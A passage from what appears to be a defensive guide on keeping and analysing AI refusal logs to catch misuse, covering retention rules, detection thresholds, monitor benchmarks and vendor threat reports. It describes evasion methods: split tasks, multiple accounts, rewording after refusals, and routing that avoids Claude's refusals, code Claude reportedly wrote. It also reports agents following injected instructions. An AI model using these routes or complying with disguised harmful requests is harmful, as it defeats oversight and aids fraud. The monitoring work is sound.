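| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | None; the text is in storage that the customer controls | The same images only |
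| Private Retention | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | The same images, or where the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Yes |

OpenAI can move an exempt customer to either of the last two for particular models after giving written notice. For Safety Retention, the move must be reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The operator should keep the notice so that a reviewer can use its date to determine when OpenAI could have begun storing text.

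### How Amazon's data-sharing requirement changed

In June, AWS required customers using Fable 5 to opt in to data sharing through a retention mode called `provider_data_share`, which let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days and have people review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that no other mode was available. Until then, model developers had never received customers' text from Bedrock, and many companies had approved the service on that basis.

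The cloud security researcher Chris Farris argued that AWS had given up Bedrock's main advantage, its position as a neutral party between customers and developers. He also complained that the setting went live in the same minute as the models, with no warning to security teams.

AWS has since replaced this mode with `aws_review`, under which AWS staff rather than Anthropic staff review the text. AWS still accepts the old setting but no longer shares anything because of it. An operator that wants to rule out sharing should still switch to the new mode, because the old one leaves a permission that AWS could use if its policy changed again.

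AWS's abuse detection page limits human review by AWS staff to traffic that a classifier flagged, but its retention page allows staff to review any request to the two Fable models. A customer with strict confidentiality duties should plan for the broader access.

Neither mode makes AWS keep text from every model. For example, AWS stores no text from Claude Opus 4.8 for an account set to `aws_review`, because that model doesn't require retention. The setting also applies to one AWS region at a time, so two offices of the same company that use different regions could leave different records.

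An auditor can search CloudTrail for changes to the setting. InfoQ warns that changes made through the newer endpoint appear under `bedrock-mantle.amazonaws.com`, so a search limited to `bedrock.amazonaws.com` would miss them.

The change moved the evidence from Anthropic to AWS. If the bank user sends five requests through an application on Bedrock and three through another that uses Anthropic directly, neither company has all eight.

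It is less clear who holds the log on Google Cloud. Google tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whereas Anthropic says that retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. Google's wording may date from June, but an operator should still get the answer in writing.

### Objections from customers and the providers' replies

Many companies object to outsiders reading their text, even to investigate misuse. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies hold safety reports. Strict rules often govern who may see this material.

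Anthropic first responded by restricting access. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations it keeps under the 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them for certain reasons, such as when a conversation is flagged, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys.

These controls didn't solve the contract problem. A developer that receives a customer's data from a host becomes a sub-processor, another company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf. The customer may then have to amend contracts, update its published list of vendors and notify its own clients. One healthcare user quoted by InfoQ had a health-data agreement with AWS but none that covered Anthropic.

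Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the option that lets customers store the text in their own cloud accounts, entered public beta in November. Customers hold the encryption keys, and on the providers' side only automated systems can read the text. On Bedrock and on Google's own version of the service, the cloud company runs these systems. Alerts, called Safety Cases, contain neither prompts nor responses, according to Pogorelec. The customer's investigators have to find the text in their own storage, so the customer needs to keep it long enough to act on an alert.

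OpenAI's similar system, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), gives the customer the full alert but gives OpenAI only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to restrict an account, and a customer who wants to appeal can choose to send the text. OpenAI might therefore know that the writing assistant's account produced a severe fraud alert, but not whether the bank user was a criminal or a fraud trainer.

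Customer keys protect stored copies from the provider's staff and from anyone who steals the files. The provider's software can still read the text, which it must do to find misuse. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claim that its system traces patterns while no employee reads the content. OpenAI's terms now refer to a technical white paper. Customers can use it to examine the design, but they would need an audit to confirm that the running system matches it.

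Leaving review to the customer can also send alerts to the people responsible for the misuse. Anthropic acknowledges that a person who looks at a flag can confirm real misuse and clear false positives, and under the new arrangement that person works for the customer. This suits a bank dealing with a stolen password or a dishonest employee, but not a customer whose own management is behind the misuse. Limiting the arrangement to eligible organizations presumably reduces that risk.

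Google gives customers less control over encryption keys. It doesn't encrypt any of its abuse-monitoring logs with customer-managed keys, although it keeps the logs in the customer's chosen region or environment.

### European rules on logs

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, sets no fixed retention period for misuse logs. A company must have a lawful reason to keep personal data, tell people that it keeps the data, and delete the data when it no longer needs them for that purpose. A refused request can contain personal data about the intended victim as well as the user.

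An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* relies on the legal ground of "legitimate interests" for detecting misuse, which requires a company to weigh its reasons against the rights of the people concerned. The policy covers services where Anthropic decides how to use the data, such as its consumer chatbot. When a business builds on Anthropic's models, that business is the controller, the party with the main legal responsibility. The operator of the writing assistant would therefore have to justify keeping its own log of the bank requests and answer a user who asks to see it.

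Choosing a European location can change what is recorded and where it is reviewed or stored. OpenAI requires a project that stores data in Europe to use one of the exemptions or special retention arrangements, so the operator can't combine European storage with the default 30-day log. Microsoft keeps human review of European deployments in the European Economic Area. On Bedrock, cross-region inference can send a request to another region for processing, and AWS then stores the retained text in that region.

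Some legal concerns remain wherever a log is stored. Farris raised the US CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when the data are abroad. Moving a log from Anthropic to AWS doesn't avoid that law, because both companies are American. Encrypting the log with keys that only the customer holds gives more protection.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and the organizations that use them to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. These logs record events and needn't contain every prompt. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so an operator of such a system should confirm the current date. An ordinary writing assistant usually wouldn't count as high-risk.

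Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under the Act to document and report serious incidents. This duty sets no period for keeping prompts, but a developer that deletes everything immediately will find an incident harder to document.

### Choosing periods for an operator's own log

An operator can avoid choosing one period for everything. For the writing assistant, a reasonable starting point might be:

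| Material | Period | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| All requests and answers | 30 days | Automated checks only |
| Refused or flagged requests, plus the same user's other requests from 30 days before and after | Six months | Two or three named investigators |
| Text in an open case | Until the case and any appeal end | People working on the case |
| Hashed user ID, time, layer, category and score, without text | Two years | The security team |

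These periods are judgment calls, and a hospital would probably choose shorter ones for its text. The second row helps most in the bank case because the first refusal makes the system save the user's surrounding requests, including the three that no classifier would flag. The system still deletes other customers' text after 30 days.

The copying has to be automatic, because if the first refusal comes on 1 June and an analyst opens the alert on 3 July, the text is no longer in the 30-day store. False positives will also keep some innocent users' requests on file for six months, so an investigator who clears a flag should be able to delete the extra copies at once.

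The operator should log every time someone opens the text and keep that log where the investigators can't change it. A collection of attempted frauds, including pretexts and working fragments, would be useful to a dishonest employee.

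## Finding misuse across many refused requests

Suppose the operator kept every record of the bank user's first five requests. The gateway filter blocked one, the input classifier blocked one, the model declined two, and the output filter cut off the last. No layer refused more than two, which is ordinary for a busy account. To find all five, an analyst has to combine the logs:

1. Attach the same user identifier to every request before the gateway filter runs.
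2. Convert the refusals from all layers into one format.
3. Group them by user, and by session within each user.
4. Compare the wording of the requests in each group.
5. Set a threshold for the number of refusals, their similarity, or both.
6. Send each group that crosses the threshold to a reviewer, with the answered requests around it.

### Putting one identity on every request

On Azure, as on Bedrock, an application usually calls the model under its own identity, so it has to pass the user's identity separately, as Journey of the Geek's *Defender for AI and User Context* explains. Microsoft's report on abusive users uses the `user` field, while Defender's alerts use `UserSecurityContext`. An operator who fills in only one of these fields can identify users in only one of the two tools.

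An internal account number is a better identifier than an email address, because a user who changes address would otherwise look like a new person. The operator should hash the number with a secret key. Without a key, anyone with a list of account numbers could hash them all and look for matches.

When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier from its models, and it currently can't unblock individual identifiers. If a marketing team shares one login on the writing assistant, the whole team could lose access because of one member's phishing attempts.

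### Counting attempts instead of log entries

One attempt can leave several entries. In the merged log, the bank user's requests might look like this:

| Request | Gateway filter | Input classifier | Model | Output filter | Entries with a flag or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | 1 |
| 2 | Passed | Blocked, then blocked two automatic retries | Not reached | Not reached | 3 |
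| 3 | Flagged | Passed | Declined | Passed | 2 |
| 4 | Passed | Passed | Declined | Passed | 1 |
| 5 | Passed | Passed | Began to answer | Stopped the answer | 1 |
| 6–8 | Passed | Passed | Answered | Passed | 0 |

The user made five refused attempts, but a simple count gives eight. Each attempt needs its own ID, shared by retries and later layers, to avoid double counting. The format also needs separate values for "passed" and "not reached". If the software leaves both blank, an analyst could conclude that the model found nothing wrong with request 1.

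An analyst needs to count refusals both per session and per user. Five refusals within ten minutes in one session suggest that someone is working on a single goal. But a user who opens a new session for each rewording of a request has only one refusal in each, so the repeated attempts show up only in the user's total.

### Four patterns and the records they need

| Pattern | How it appears in the merged log | Records needed |
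|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewrites | A few refusals with the same aim and different wording | Text of the refused requests, in order, with any replies |
| Many slight variations of one prompt | Dozens or hundreds of near-copies, often minutes apart | Counts and times, plus some form of the text to confirm the match |
| A task split into harmless parts | Few refusals or none | Text of the answered requests, the answers and any tool calls |
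| One actor with several accounts | Similar requests under different identifiers | Text or a numerical form of it from all accounts, and sign-up, payment and network details |

Near-copies are the easiest to match. Software can split each prompt into shingles, the short overlapping runs of words that Google uses for some of its logs, and calculate the share that two prompts have in common:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

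*A* and *B* are the two sets of shingles, and the formula divides the number of shingles they share by the number of distinct shingles in the two sets combined. Suppose someone changes one word in the middle of a 200-word prompt, and no three-word sequence repeats within either version. Each version has 198 three-word shingles, and they share 195, so the similarity is 195/201, or 0.97.

The measure works badly on short requests. "An urgent notice from the bank" and "an urgent letter from the bank" share one shingle out of seven, for a score of 0.14. Odd characters can also hide a match. Zhang and colleagues suggest logging the difference between the raw text and a version with standardised characters, and counting invisible characters. The comparison should use the standardised version.

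Embeddings work better for the bank user's rewrites. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so a request for a phishing message "for staff training" and a request for one "for a novel" should have similar lists. But a real fraud trainer's requests would also be similar. High similarity is evidence that several requests belong to one project, but someone still has to find out what the project is.

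### Elastic's rule for repeated violations

The security software company Elastic publishes detection rules that operators can install. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024) searches Bedrock's invocation logs for entries where a guardrail detected a violation. It counts these entries by user, model and cloud account, and raises a medium-severity alert if any count is greater than one. Elastic says the rule runs every ten minutes and covers the past hour.

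The rule's title mentions a session, but the query has no session field, so two unrelated conversations in the same hour count together. The query also counts violations separately for each model, so a user with one violation on each of two models doesn't trigger an alert.

If the `user.id` field identifies the operator's server instead of the end user, the rule will treat everyone who uses the writing assistant as one person.

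In the merged log above, the rule would count at most two of the bank user's five attempts, and only if the gateway filter was a Bedrock guardrail and its flag on request 3 appeared in the invocation log. The rule doesn't count the model's own refusals.

Elastic warns that misunderstandings and overly strict policies can cause false alerts. It advises reviewers to read the account's prompts and responses from the past 24 hours, look for other alerts from the past 48 hours, and check whether the user is testing a new guardrail.

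Elastic has two companion rules. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Policy Violations Within a Single Blocked Request* has low severity, presumably because one badly worded prompt can break several policies. *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* flags a user with more than five calls that skipped the guardrail. Its query sorts calls into one-minute periods but then counts by user alone, so the calls don't have to fall in the same minute.

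### Azure's report on users

Azure can score users for the operator. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) announced a public preview of the feature. For the report on users, Microsoft requires a content filter on the model, a user ID in each request, and a database that the operator sets up to hold the results. Without the ID, the operator gets totals for blocked requests but no list of users.

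For each user on the list, the report gives an abuse score from 0 to 1, the score's trend, the date of the analysis, and the number and share of abusive requests, in total and by category. It doesn't include the prompts, so the analyst has to look those up in the operator's log. Microsoft advises operators to check the result against other evidence before slowing or suspending a user's access.

The bank user might not appear on the list, because the feature's charts of blocked requests cover hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, and a phishing message doesn't fit any of these categories.

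### Setting a threshold

An operator can estimate how many false alerts a threshold will cause. If an account sends *n* requests and each has the same independent probability *p* of a flag, the chance of at least five flags is:

P(*X* ≥ 5) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* requests get a flag.

Take a harmless account that sends 200 requests a day to a classifier with a 0.5% false positive rate. It gets one false flag a day on average, and the chance of five or more is about 0.355%. Among 100,000 such accounts, that means about 355 false alerts a day. (A common shortcut, the Poisson approximation, gives 366.)

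If an abuser makes 30 attempts, each with a 70% chance of a flag, an operator that keeps every record is almost certain to find five or more flags. If the operator keeps only a random tenth of requests, each attempt has a 7% chance of leaving a flag in the log, and the chance of finding five or more falls to about 5.5%.

Lowering the threshold recovers some of that loss:

| Records kept | Flags needed for an alert | False alerts among 100,000 harmless accounts | Chance of catching the abuser |
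|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 355 | Almost 100% |
| All | 2 | 26,400 | Almost 100% |
| A random tenth | 5 | Fewer than 1 | 5.5% |
| A random tenth | 2 | 466 | 63% |
| A random tenth | 1 | 9,500 | 89% |

With a tenth of the records, the operator can miss more than a third of such abusers while getting about as many false alerts as before. Keeping a flag and a time for every request, and the full text for fewer, would avoid missing them with little loss of privacy.

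The table also shows why Elastic's threshold of two needs its short window. Over a whole day, 26% of the harmless accounts would reach two flags. If each account sends its 200 requests over eight hours, about 0.7% would reach two in any given hour. A company with 1,000 such accounts could still expect about seven new alerts an hour.

Most alerts will be false if abusers are rare. With 100 abusers alongside the 100,000 harmless accounts, the threshold of five produces about 455 alerts, of which 22% are real. With ten abusers, fewer than 3% of alerts would be real.

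#### Where the independence assumption fails

The calculation assumes that flags are independent, which is wrong for many harmless accounts. Someone who teaches fraud prevention regularly writes about fraud, and an awkward output format can trigger the same classifier on every request.

Suppose 1% of the harmless accounts do specialised work with a 5% false positive rate, and the rest have a rate of about 0.45%. The average is still 0.5%, but the expected number of false alerts rises from 355 to about 1,200. Four in five of these alerts come from the 1,000 specialised accounts, which would probably cross the threshold again the next day.

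Abusers' flags aren't independent either, because people reuse a wording that passes. If this abuser finds such a wording on the fourth attempt, the log may contain only three flags. Comparing the later requests with the refused ones could reveal the pattern, but only if someone kept both.

The threshold also depends on the classifier and on what the operator counts. Alfano and colleagues set their cyber probe to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations. At a 5% rate, an account with 200 harmless agent conversations a day would reach five flags on 97% of days. An operator should therefore measure the false positive rate on its own traffic, and compare each specialised account with its own past behaviour as well as with other accounts.

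### Split tasks within one account

A threshold on refusals can't detect a harmful task if every part of it passes. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) measured how often parts pass, using 253 harmful agent tasks that a model split into about six parts each. Three safety classifiers read each part alone and labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the parts harmless. If each of six parts has an independent 3% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is 17%, and the chance of at least two is about 1%.

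The evidence can be ambiguous even when a reviewer has every request. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website, which could be a test of the site or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers. The number of clicks and the sites involved would help a reviewer tell the difference more than the wording of the requests would.

One remedy is to judge the user's history as a whole. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, first showed a classifier each user's most recent prompts. This failed when they mixed in so many harmless questions that the suspicious ones were no longer among the most recent. They then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model read them together.

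They measured the results with AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama-3-70B as the reader, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a smaller safety classifier they trained on similar attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Mixing in harmless questions still raised the false positive rate considerably.

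This method suits an operator that wants to store less text, because it needs only 30 prompts per user. If the bank user had sent just the eight requests, all of them would fit within that limit. On an account with months of other work, the polite customer notice would probably be left out because other prompts looked worse.

### The unified misuse monitoring benchmark

A monitor can identify a harmful conversation and still raise its alert at the wrong moment. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested both abilities on about 6,200 agent conversations. The collection has four parts:

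- 1,165 conversations built from split tasks, about half of them harmful.
- 582 harmful split tasks with harmless requests mixed in.
- 1,644 "refusal twins", which copy a harmful conversation up to some point and then have the agent refuse.
- 2,828 conversations in which an email or other tool result contains malicious instructions. The agent follows them in about two-thirds of these and refuses in the rest.

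Each harmful conversation has a harm window, which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects passwords, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within the window.

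The benchmark compares 17 monitor set-ups. These are the results for four of them, all using the model Gemma 4, at settings that flag no more than 10% of harmless conversations:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: first flag in window | Malicious instructions: AUC | Malicious instructions: first flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 0.90 | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
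| The whole conversation, for the combined intent of the tasks | 0.96 | 17% | 0.52 | No usable setting |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 0.95 | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Suspicious quotations from the conversation | 0.95 | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

The monitor that looked for combined intent was the best of the four at detecting split tasks, but it performed close to chance at detecting malicious instructions. An operator whose agents read email should test monitors on both.

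Even the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window in only half of the split tasks. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. Early flags are a serious problem when the monitor stops the agent, because it may interrupt innocent work. They matter less in later review, where an analyst can read the rest of the conversation.

The refusal twins, in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, are the most relevant to refused requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these twins on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. An investigator might disagree, since the user did ask for harm. The merged log can support both views if it records an attempt by the user and no harmful action by the agent.

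These results probably overstate the monitors' performance. The main scores use thresholds chosen on the test data, and choosing them on separate data lowered Gemma's timing score on split tasks by about 0.12 on average. Gemma 4 also wrote all the agents' messages in the completed conversations, and language models chose the start of the window for split tasks. In a check of 40 conversations, two models picked exactly the same message 67.5% of the time. A 10% false positive rate would produce 10,000 flags from 100,000 harmless conversations, so few operators could have a person review every flag.

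### One actor with several accounts

If the bank user spreads the eight requests over eight accounts, grouping by user finds at most one refusal per account, so the analyst has to compare requests across accounts. *Clio* (2024) describes how Anthropic used an analysis tool to do a version of this and found coordinated misuse that was invisible in individual conversations.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a system that compares accounts while requests arrive:

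1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system computes an embedding and places the request in a cluster with similar requests from any account.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries and drops duplicates.
4. When a cluster's highest scores add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads those entries together and decides whether to refuse the current request. A single suspicious request can also trigger this check.

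For about 99% of traffic, the system adds almost no delay because the language model reads so few clusters. In tests with cyberattacks hidden among harmless conversations, at ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught up to 87% of attacks while refusing something in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one and a false positive rate of about 1.5%, the system caught 66% and the ordinary monitor caught 55%. A real service may have a far higher proportion of harmless traffic, so the system's advantage could be smaller there.

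The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the team hadn't designed it to do. Six testers attacked it for two months under 1,159 user IDs, and they tended to reuse variants of the same prompt when they changed IDs. A refused request can therefore help identify the sender's next account, if the operator keeps the request's embedding after closing the first account.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no identity. It uses a model trained to place parts of the same harmful task close together even when their wording has little in common, as with the bank user's customer notice and sign-in form. TwinGate blocks a request if it lies close enough to an earlier one. A separate check finds near-copies of earlier requests and reuses the earlier decision, which reduces false positives.

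TwinGate interrupted 77% of split tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Requiring two earlier matches instead of one reduced the interruption rate to 73%, and requiring three reduced it to 51%. Requiring more matches also let more parts of a task through before the first block. At a million harmless requests a day, a 0.2% rate would wrongly block 2,000 a day.

Any such comparison is limited because, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, the same log could come from one person who combines all the answers or from several strangers who each want one. If nothing else connects the accounts, no analysis of the requests can tell these cases apart. All ten defences they tested either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests, and they prove that the problem gets worse when attackers can retry.

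They conclude that a service needs other evidence or controls, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for creating new ones. The writing assistant's operator could, for example, require a verified phone number or payment card before a new account can send many requests. These checks make the service less private and harder to join, so an operator might reserve them for its riskier features.

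### Sending a case to a reviewer

A case for review should contain the merged timeline, the refused wording with changes marked, and the answered requests from before and after the refusals. Without the last three requests in the bank case, a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the user had given up. The case should also include the reason the software selected it, because five refusals on one account require different checks from a match with someone else's prompt.

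Microsoft staff who review flagged content can confirm or correct the classifier's decision, according to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*. An operator can have its own reviewers do the same, and use their corrections to measure how often the groups flagged at each threshold are real cases. Reviewers should also read a few random groups from just below the threshold to look for missed abusers.

If a reviewer clears a fraud trainer, the log needs to include the reason and an expiry date, or the same account will return to the queue the next day. A permanent exemption would be worse, because anyone who stole the trainer's password could use the exemption too.

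## Using refusal records in threat intelligence and incident review

Once a reviewer confirms that the bank user was attempting fraud, the operator can close the account. The records are still useful for threat intelligence and, if the bank's customers later lose money, for an incident review.

AI companies publish some of their investigations. The reports rarely give the source of each finding, but they usually contain enough detail for readers to make a reasonable guess.

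### Four cases from Anthropic's September report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company's investigators find cases through detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence*.

One case began in May 2026, when a biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed experiments on how the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, could spread more easily and evade immunity. It described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, but Anthropic still investigated because the combination of the content and the institution was worrying.

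The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used zero data retention to hide the researchers' requests. However, its developers used Claude through other accounts that weren't covered by that arrangement, where they described the researchers as customers who were sensitive to blocks. The developers had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

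In another case, an Iranian actor built phishing pages and malware aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into ordinary-looking web development tasks across smaller sessions. The results included a fake antivirus login page that sent captured passwords to Telegram, which is close to what the bank user wanted from the plain sign-in form.

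A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

In the last case, All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence operations, told Anthropic about a network producing pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic. Claude had written scripts and employment contracts for the network but refused to name real people as militants, which would have drawn security forces to them. The actor then switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources.

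The table sorts the findings by their likely source. "Inferred" marks a source that Anthropic doesn't state.

| Case | Refused requests | Answered requests | Account and network data | Outside tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya research | The virus, the aims and the institute | The developers' fallback to another model (inferred) | The route through US infrastructure (inferred) | None named |
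| Iranian phishing | The wish for openly malicious tools | Fake login pages and malware | 16 organizations with one operator each (inferred) | None named |
| Yemeni missiles | Not described | Guidance software and the failed test (inferred) | The group's location (inferred) | None named |
| Central African radio | The wish to expose named people to security forces | Scripts, contracts and forged documents | The link between the account and its organization (inferred) | The original lead and confirmation of identities |

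Anthropic names the layer that refused only in the chikungunya case. It was a classifier, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the classifier acted before the answer began or partway through. In the Iranian and Central African cases, "Claude refused" suggests the model's own reply, although Anthropic also uses "refusal" for classifier blocks. In the Yemeni case, "our safeguards blocked" could mean either a classifier block or the model's own refusal.

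### What the refused requests revealed

Refused requests were most informative about users' aims. The radio scripts show that someone wanted to promote Russia and attack France, but only the refused request shows a willingness to put named people in danger. A Chinese operation that was recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria obtained messages and profiles, but the requests Claude declined show that it also wanted covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas.

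Refusal records also preserve the actor's original language. A Turkish company was building an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia. When Claude refused a request, the actor negotiated more innocuous wording and kept working towards the same capability. An analyst who had only the accepted version could mistake the project for ordinary political software. With both versions, the analyst can search for the innocuous wording on other accounts and know what it probably means.

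The blocked grant application identified the target organism and the institution, just as a blocked phishing request might name a bank. Direct requests for malware can also reveal which tools someone wants, although Anthropic doesn't list the requests Claude refused in the Iranian case.

A refused request doesn't show that someone can carry out a plan or has even started. Anthropic concluded that the chikungunya project had gone beyond a funding proposal only because Claude later helped edit the project's research materials. Those materials described the changes to the virus as a loss of function, so an analyst who hadn't seen the blocked application might have found them less alarming.

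### What only the answered requests could show

Answered requests can contain working code and evidence of operations. For example, the Yemeni group's questions about the failed rocket test connect the software to a physical launch. A log of blocked requests might have shown an interest in missiles, but not that anyone had fired one.

An analyst also needs the model's answers to judge how much it helped. In a second biological case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Because classifiers block this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. Anthropic read the exchanges and judged the help limited, mostly clerical support with data analysis and study design. In a third case, the much stronger Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete application for research on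 orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

An answer given after a refusal can completely change the assessment of an incident. Claude refused to write a weekly report for a Chinese security operation that monitored people likely to protest. After the user rewrote the prompt, Claude produced guidance naming ten private citizens to target. An investigator who stopped at the refusal would have wrongly recorded that the safeguards worked.

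Some operations leave almost no refusals. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. Its instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. A Russian buyer evading export controls asked for price quotes and tender documents, and each request was ordinary on its own. An analyst who looked only at accounts with refusals would miss both operations.

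An actor can also avoid creating refusals. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator regained access within days and changed the routing. Before releasing the new version, the developers tested it with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of those prompts reached Claude. If the routing worked, Anthropic would receive no request to block. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers presented it as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

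### The latest reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian operation and an Iranian one. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the Russian users mainly asked ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them create the campaign material.

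Those reports described a supposed research centre in Latin America that the Russians appeared to control through an invented person. A filter is unlikely to block someone who is writing a report for a manager, so these findings probably came from answered requests. OpenAI's statement that the users connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, must be based at least partly on account or network data.

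Internal reports can reveal more than propaganda, but the people who write them also have reasons to exaggerate their success, so outside evidence helps. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that much of the centre's published material seemed to be original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know about the Russian connection. An analyst who assumed that ChatGPT had written all of it would overestimate ChatGPT's contribution.

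The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and of other companies' tools. Google wouldn't normally hold refusal records for another company's model, so its evidence about those tools presumably comes from elsewhere. The May edition names three sources: Gemini, the group's own research, and Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. Mandiant is Google's incident response business.

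Mandiant's work can show what an attacker did inside a victim's network, which even a complete log of prompts and answers may not contain. Google says it protects Gemini by using classifiers, building protections into the model, and disabling malicious accounts. A refusal can happen at more than one of these layers, so a finding that Gemini "refused" would not show which layer was responsible.

One company's records can also start another company's investigation. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its platform, which led Anthropic to an account that wrote Kenyan political posts in batches of 50.

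### The 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The team summarised each account's activity, then matched the techniques in the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations.

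The most common activity was preparation, with 560 of the accounts using Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. The actor behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had the maximum score and used 30 techniques, but several low-risk actors used more.

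The risk score combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add these parts instead of multiplying them, so that a zero in one doesn't erase the others. That choice matters for refused requests. Suppose each part ran from 0 to 10, and the bank user's five refused requests scored 6 for threat profile, 0 for the model's contribution and 1 for impact:

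| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 6 × 0 × 1 | 0 |
| Addition | 6 + 0 + 1 | 7 |

An account whose requests were all refused would look harmless under multiplication, but addition keeps it on the list and raises its score if the model later helps.

The analysis can't show how much refusals contributed to detection, because it doesn't separate refused requests from answered ones. The sample may also favour accounts that got answers, because the team chose accounts with enough detail to map, and an account abandoned after one blocked request would rarely have enough.

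The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of that increase, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge.

The individual case studies are even more selective. Anthropic describes them as its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. For scale, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June (Anthropic, 2026), many of them probably for reasons unrelated to the crimes in its threat reports.

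An operator can't use the published cases to estimate how often a refusal leads to something serious, because they don't include the number of refusals that investigators checked and dismissed. Anthropic offers one partial comparison. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 biological research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science.

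### The order of work in an incident review

Suppose a bank reports that a fake notice has tricked its customers, and the wording matches something from the writing assistant. The operator's reviewer could work in this order:

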